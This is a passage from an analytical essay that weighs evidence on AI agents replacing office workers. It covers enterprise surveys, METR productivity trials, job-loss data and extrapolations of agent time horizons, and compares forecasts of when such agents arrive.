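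Most companies have avoided such problems by giving agents far less freedom. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents that companies were using or piloting, and studied 20 cases in depth. Of the surveyed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to check their output. In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that prepares requests for medical insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks. It works alone within each step but can't change the order.

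Some of these companies found that the instructions and checks a team has built around an old model can stop working with a new one, so some teams kept old models running beside new ones. Employers don't have this problem when they replace one employee with a better one.

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025 and drew some of their respondents from their own professional networks. Companies probably allow longer runs now that agents can handle longer tasks. But human review remains a large expense, and the amount a company needs depends on more than the agent's accuracy. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a method to find the cheapest review policy that reaches a chosen level of reliability. In one result, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also cites, two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability,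 one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The system that needed less review probably gave clearer signs of which results to distrust.

Responsibility for errors is the hardest part of a job to transfer to an agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Employers answer for their employees' mistakes too, but employees have a reason to be careful because they can lose their job or professional licence. A company that uses an agent has to make someone else responsible for the agent's work, and that person will reasonably want to check it.

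### Software development

Agents have gone furthest in software. Programmers already store their work as text and keep old versions, so they can undo an agent's mistakes, and automatic tests catch many of those mistakes quickly.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the code in its live products and systems. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), and the company saw no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. But in an interview the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

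The 88% figure shows that writing most of the code is very different from doing most of the work. If programmers spend a third of their time writing code and AI reduces that to zero, they can produce at most 50% more, because the rest of the job takes as long as before. But the figure doesn't mean that agents can do only 12% of a programmer's job. "Steer" could cover anything from one sentence of guidance to hours of correction, and managers steer human programmers as well.

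Abnormal AI's *Nora, Our First Agent Employee* describes a more ambitious use. The cybersecurity company says Nora, its custom-built agent system, submits more than 200 code changes a day and handles about 1,000 requests from staff on Slack. Sales teams use it to prepare for meetings, and support and marketing staff run their own workflows through it. These are a company's claims about its own system, and the number of submitted changes doesn't show how much work they saved. The company began looking for a way to give all its staff access to language models in May 2024, and Nora grew out of a Slack bot. Although the company calls Nora an employee, it is a good example of the laborious integration that Aschenbrenner expected before the drop-in worker.

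In early 2025, METR ran a trial to measure directly how much AI helps programmers, with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by about 20%, which is a reason to be careful with surveys in which people rate their own productivity.

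METR (2026) published an update in February, based on a second trial that began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original group | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025 | Ten from the original group | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
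| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18% reduction in time would let a developer complete about 22% more tasks. Both of the later intervals include zero, so on their own they don't prove that AI helped. METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because the developers who expected most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

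This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one 20-hour task that AI reduces to two hours. AI cuts the total time for all ten tasks by 47%, from 38 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the trial shows no effect.

METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more developers. Some participants couldn't say how long a task took because they did other work while an agent ran. METR now considers this method unreliable, although its *Progress Report* concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. The trials predate the strongest current agents. They show that AI went from hindering a group of experts to probably helping them within a year, but they don't give a usable estimate of how much it helps in December 2026.

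### How widely companies use agents

Outside software, most of the evidence comes from surveys of managers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports the results of the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. About a fifth of all respondents said their organisations were scaling coding agents, and 32% said theirs had decided against buying some software because they could build it with such tools.

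The reported effect on profit has hardly changed. As in 2025, 37% of respondents credited AI with at least some effect on operating profit, and only about 6% reported a significant effect that accounted for 5% or more of profit. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. Some of them may be wrong, as the developers in METR's study were. An organisation can also lose the time its employees save, for example when a report takes half as long to write but waits just as long for approval.

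The most successful companies in McKinsey's survey had redesigned their workflows around AI instead of adding it to existing ones. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of current systems, though McKinsey earns money by advising companies on such redesigns.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, found even less effect. It covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and its co-authors include staff of the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no impact on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

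The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Anyone who believed that drop-in workers would arrive by the end of 2027 would expect much larger changes. The executives could be badly wrong, since the survey took place before the strong models of the past six months, and few people plan for a sudden jump. But their answers show that companies weren't preparing for one.

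How much autonomy companies grant agents is harder to establish. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents said they let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Company policy rarely changes that fast, so some of the drop probably reflects different respondents.

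A few teams may have changed completely without moving the averages much. Mollick hears from executives at very different companies that teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, finishing projects that used to take dozens of people months. These are anecdotes, and the executives have probably remembered the most striking cases. But such teams would explain how agents can be extremely useful to some people while company-wide figures barely change. Mollick says the rest of the organisation struggles to coordinate with these teams, and political infighting often follows.

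### Replacing staff, and hiring them back

Customer service has the best-known cases of replacement. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats, doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna kept the AI assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

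In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it was cutting 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced the number of calls. But the staff union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to deal with them. In August the bank apologised and told the affected staff they could keep their jobs.

Both companies used systems much weaker than today's agents, so their difficulties are poor evidence about what would happen now. They are a better reason to be cautious about company announcements, since a company can report that AI is doing the work of hundreds of people long before it knows whether customers are satisfied, and a later correction usually gets less attention.

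Companies also cut jobs less often than they expect to. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, only about half that share reported a reduction. The share expecting cuts has since risen to 39%.

*The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted more than 100,000 US job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. US employers normally lay off or dismiss well over 1.5 million people a month, so these cuts are about 1% of the six-month total. The true number of cuts due to AI could be higher, because many companies give no reason or a different one. It could also be lower, because companies may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales if investors prefer that explanation.

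### What the employment figures can show

Layoff counts leave out people whom companies never hired. A November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios described in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

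The timing suggests AI can't be the whole explanation. In April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old, and its time horizon on software tasks was a few minutes. Interest rates had risen steeply over the previous year, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI could still have deepened the decline later, by doing some of the work or by making managers reluctant to hire for jobs they expected it to take over. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old rate.

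The link between AI and jobs is closer in call centres. Revelio Labs (2026) reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. AI is a plausible cause because much call-centre work consists of short, repetitive conversations, the kind of task on which agents are most reliable.

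The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. Companies have also moved customers to apps and websites that need no conversation. The Philippine industry association says contact centres and related firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, so offshoring may account for some of the losses in richer countries, though not for a worldwide decline. A fall of 5.3% in nearly three years also looks more like partial automation than drop-in replacement of workers.

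Productivity figures can overstate how much work AI agents do, because AI can raise national output without doing anyone's job. Jason Furman (2026), an economist who advised President Obama, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom. The construction and the extra consumer spending add to output whether or not the agents in the data centres are useful. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

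Weak productivity growth doesn't rule out AI as a cause of the missing jobs, however. The United States has about 160 million employees, so if AI were doing all the work of the 1.5 million missing ones, output per worker would be only about 1% higher, or less than 0.3% a year since spring 2023. A change that small is hard to distinguish from normal variation in the statistics, even though the loss of those jobs would matter a great deal to graduates looking for a first office job.

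True drop-in workers would leave a much clearer pattern. Employment would fall in jobs that people can do entirely by computer, while the amount of that work stayed the same or grew. Nurses and electricians would be largely unaffected, whereas a recession would reduce employment in many jobs of both kinds, computer-based and hands-on. Experienced staff would lose work along with beginners, because a drop-in worker would also learn the job. Prices for services such as bookkeeping and translation would fall towards the cost of running an agent. These changes would follow within months of a model's release, before companies had time to reorganise.

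Small firms rarely have engineers to connect an agent to their systems, so they have the most to gain from one that needs no integration. If such agents were available, small firms should adopt them at least as fast as large companies do. In the McKinsey survey, however, the share of smaller organisations scaling agents didn't rise between 2025 and 2026.

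## Extrapolating to a date, and how forecasters have revised

If agents' time horizon on software tasks keeps doubling at its recent pace, it will reach a working month at a 50% success rate in mid-2027, well before Aschenbrenner's deadline. Requiring an 80% success rate moves the date to early 2028. Forecasters disagree about whether the trend applies to other office work at all, and their dates for AI that could do nearly every job range from 2027 to 2040.

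### From a working week to a working month

If H₀ is the horizon today and d is the number of months it takes to double, the horizon after t months is

horizon(t) = H₀ × 2^(t ÷ d)

The time needed to reach a target length is therefore

t = d × log₂(target ÷ H₀)

The calculation starts from 40 hours on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published their update. The 40 hours is a round number for the "working week" in news reports about the best models. A working month of 167 hours is log₂(167 ÷ 40) ≈ 2.06 doublings away. That takes 7.4 months at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or 14.4 months at the older pace of seven.

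The 80% horizon was 18% as long as the 50% horizon for GPT-5 and about 19% as long for Claude Mythos Preview. If the ratio is one fifth, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 doublings.

| Target | Success rate | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three working weeks (120 hours) | 50% | May 2027 | October 2027 |
| A working month (167 hours) | 50% | July 2027 | February 2028 |
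| Three working weeks | 80% | January 2028 | March 2029 |
| A working month | 80% | March 2028 | June 2029 |

On the fast trend, the 50% horizon would be about 530 hours at the end of 2027, a little over three working months. The 80% horizon would be about 105 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Whether these horizons match a forecast of projects that take "weeks" depends on how many failures an employer will accept.

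METR's older published figures give similar dates. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR's doubling time for models since 2023 was 131 days. At that rate, the horizon at 50% success would reach a working month in June 2027. Starting from 5.3 hours, the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, would move the date to November 2027.

### Which assumptions matter most

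An error in the starting horizon changes the forecast dates only modestly. If the true figure is 20 hours instead of 40, every date on the fast trend is 3.6 months later. METR (2026) found in March that leaving out its publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%. It also suspected that uncertainty about how long tasks take humans inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models, perhaps by enough to justify a 30% cut, though it could not rule out 60%. Even a 60% cut would delay the fast-trend dates by less than five months. The same uncertainty probably makes 80% horizons look too short, so the real gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may be smaller than a factor of five.

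The choice of field matters far more. If agents' horizon in some job is a hundred times shorter than in software, they need another 6.6 doublings to catch up. That adds two years on the fast trend and almost four on the slow one, even if progress in that job is as fast as in software.

The pace could change in either direction. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its reasoning was that AI companies had been able to increase reinforcement learning quickly because it started as a small share of their computing budget. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no such slowdown yet.

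GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, and Mythos Preview's was about three hours in April 2026, which implies a doubling time of less than three months. These figures don't support an earlier concern among commenters on the analysis that 80% horizons seemed to have returned to a slower trend after o3, even as 50% horizons rose sharply. Part of the increase, though, probably comes from METR's change of tasks between the two measurements.

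If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time will shrink. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months. The 80% horizon would then reach a working month at the end of December 2027 instead of in March 2028. Small changes in the assumptions can move this date to either side of Aschenbrenner's deadline.

### How Cotra's forecast changed in seven weeks

Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 illustrate how hard the trend has been to use, even for an expert on it. On 14 January, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this slightly because progress might have sped up. Cotra gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be less than about 15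 hours and a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40.

Opus 4.6 came out in February. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. On 5 March Cotra wrote that agents would probably have a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. She no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress.

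The January forecast was clearly too low. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has a horizon of 40 hours. That already equals the top of Cotra's range, with more than three months of the year left. The March forecast may be a little high, since one more doubling by the end of December would bring the horizon to about 80 hours.

Forecasters have also expected too much. Before GPT-5, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonably good arguments that agents might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* concluded that progress that year had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, with none of the large jumps that bigger training runs might have produced.

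### Do projects that take months need a month-long horizon?

Cotra also questioned whether time horizons would keep their meaning beyond a few weeks. A programmer who spends an hour finding one bug can't usefully share the work, because each step depends on the previous ones. A simple browser game that takes a day is easier to divide, but its parts still affect one another constantly. On a month-long project, a team can write a plan, give the checkout page to one person and the stock records to another, and finish sooner than one person would.

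Most very long projects may therefore be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would divide the work and keep records while others carried out the parts, so no agent would have to remember the whole project.

Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because people on well-organised projects still benefit greatly from an understanding of the whole project that no list of tasks captures. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs this understanding might take two months. But agents cost little and don't tire of tedious work, so they could write far more documentation than a human team would, and the method might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

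Consistency matters because an agent that completes each part of a ten-part project with 80% probability gets all ten right on the first attempt only 11% of the time. At 99% per part, it does so 90% of the time. Splitting up a project therefore removes the need for a very long horizon but requires high reliability or good checking between the parts. Even an 80% horizon of 80 hours is about a year away on the fast trend.

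Agents had already completed a few projects of this length by March. Cotra's examples include a web browser, a C compiler and a new version of a large game, which would have taken people weeks or months. Each had a more exact specification than most managers can write for a project. A compiler can be tested on existing programs, and the original game shows what the new version should do.

### What the forecasts predict

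Forecasts that seem to contradict each other often concern different events. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* predicted task lengths. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a month-by-month scenario in *AI 2027*, with a section on a "cheap remote worker". Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, gave new dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Ege Erdil also gave dates in November.

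| Made | Forecaster | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | METR | General agents that can do a wide range of week-long tasks | In two to four years, if the trend holds |
| March 2025 | METR | Agents that carry out month-long projects alone | By the end of the decade, if the trend holds |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | "Powerful AI" that matches Nobel prizewinners in most fields and can work alone for weeks | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
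| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | A cheap public model that is better than a typical employee of the leading AI company | July 2027, in the scenario |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
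| November 2026 | Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

METR's predicted dates were too late for software. At seven months per doubling, the one-hour horizon of early 2025 would have taken until spring 2028 to reach 40 hours, but it took only about 19 months. METR had noted that using only the data from 2024 and 2025 would move its date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier. It also estimated that a tenfold error in its measurements would shift the dates by only about two years. Its prediction of "generalist" agents is harder to judge, because the week-long tasks that agents can do are still mostly technical.

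*AI 2027* comes closest to Aschenbrenner's forecast. In its scenario, a fictional company releases a model in July 2027 that costs a tenth as much as the company's best. Companies almost stop hiring programmers, but consultants who help businesses integrate AI are in great demand, so the AI worker is less "drop-in" than Aschenbrenner's. Kokotajlo and colleagues later clarified that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later.

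In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the AI Futures Project had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. In the scenario, the cheap remote worker arrives 27 months after the scenario's publication. At 75% of that pace, it would take 36 months and arrive in April 2028.

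### Promises from the developers

Anthropic's prediction is due within months. Parts of it look reasonable, since agents can use most software and sometimes finish week-long technical projects. But models that match Nobel prizewinners in most fields should easily meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and Hong found in November that none of the six models tested met it. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave the prediction about a 6% chance under a more precise definition. Redwood credited Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but wished the company had included intermediate ones that people could check earlier.

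OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents went on sale in 2025, but most executives in later surveys reported no effect on their firm's productivity.

In October 2025, Altman set a goal of having an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028. GPT-6 Astra came out in the month of the first deadline. It arguably met the goal, since an intern might have made the same mistakes Astra made in Epoch's pilot experiment, but a job title is a vague standard.

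### Why the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

By August, the AI Futures Project had already stopped relying mainly on time horizons. Nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need before a company could do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project came to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

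Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the threshold is 20, the point at which the company would rather lose its programmers than its AI. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings. That is about 21 months, which gives May 2028. This agrees with the mid-2028 median that AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported for Kokotajlo, down from late 2029. But the main input is an estimate of how much AI helps programmers, which METR has struggled to measure in its own trials.

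A larger revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

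Making progress 1.7 times as fast requires much more than making programmers 1.7 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

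The evidence for this revision is hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its range for the overall acceleration was 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If AI's share stays at 80%, the part due to AI could be from 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold, and the lower figure would give far less reason to revise. Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration from AI in October.

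AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would have to be more capable than a drop-in worker, who only has to match an ordinary hire. If the probability of such AI before 2028 is 35% to 65%, the probability that models will have the abilities Aschenbrenner described by then must be at least as high. But Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development. They also forecast what AI will be able to do, not when it will be sold, and a company could keep such a system for its own research for months before selling it.

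### What divides the forecasters

Patel had been the best-known advocate of the view that AI couldn't replace workers until it learned on the job. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but in an essay of 13 November, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, treats this as one of several major revisions that month, but also devotes a section to the many remaining sceptics.

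Mathematics was a major reason for Patel's revision, but it is an unusually favourable field for AI because a computer can check a proof. Newsroom America similarly describes the central question about METR's update as how far such progress carries over into work where success is hard to measure. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

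Much of AI research lies between these extremes. It is easy to measure whether new code trains a model faster, but choosing a research direction takes judgment. If progress on the measurable part is enough to produce much better models, AI researchers could find ways to give agents the judgment and lasting memory they lack. Current agents' poor record at learning on the job would then be weak evidence about the agents of late 2027. If judgment is the bottleneck, researchers will still have to wait for good ideas and the results of long experiments, even with faster coding.

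Erdil, one of the forecasters with longer timelines, now sees a considerable chance of an early arrival. In a debate on 27 November, Erdil put the probability of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, with a median of 2040 for full automation. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil had expected drop-in remote workers around 2045, though that date and the 2040 median may not refer to exactly the same event.

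The horizon formula can express part of this disagreement. Ramez Naam estimated a 33-fold gap between METR's tasks and real work at OpenAI. If that gap stays constant, real work lags by log₂ 33 ≈ 5 doublings, or about 18 months on the fast trend, and agents would complete month-long real projects 80% of the time in autumn 2029. If skill at real work grows more slowly than skill at checkable tasks, the lag will grow every year, and a date in the 2030s or later becomes easier to defend.
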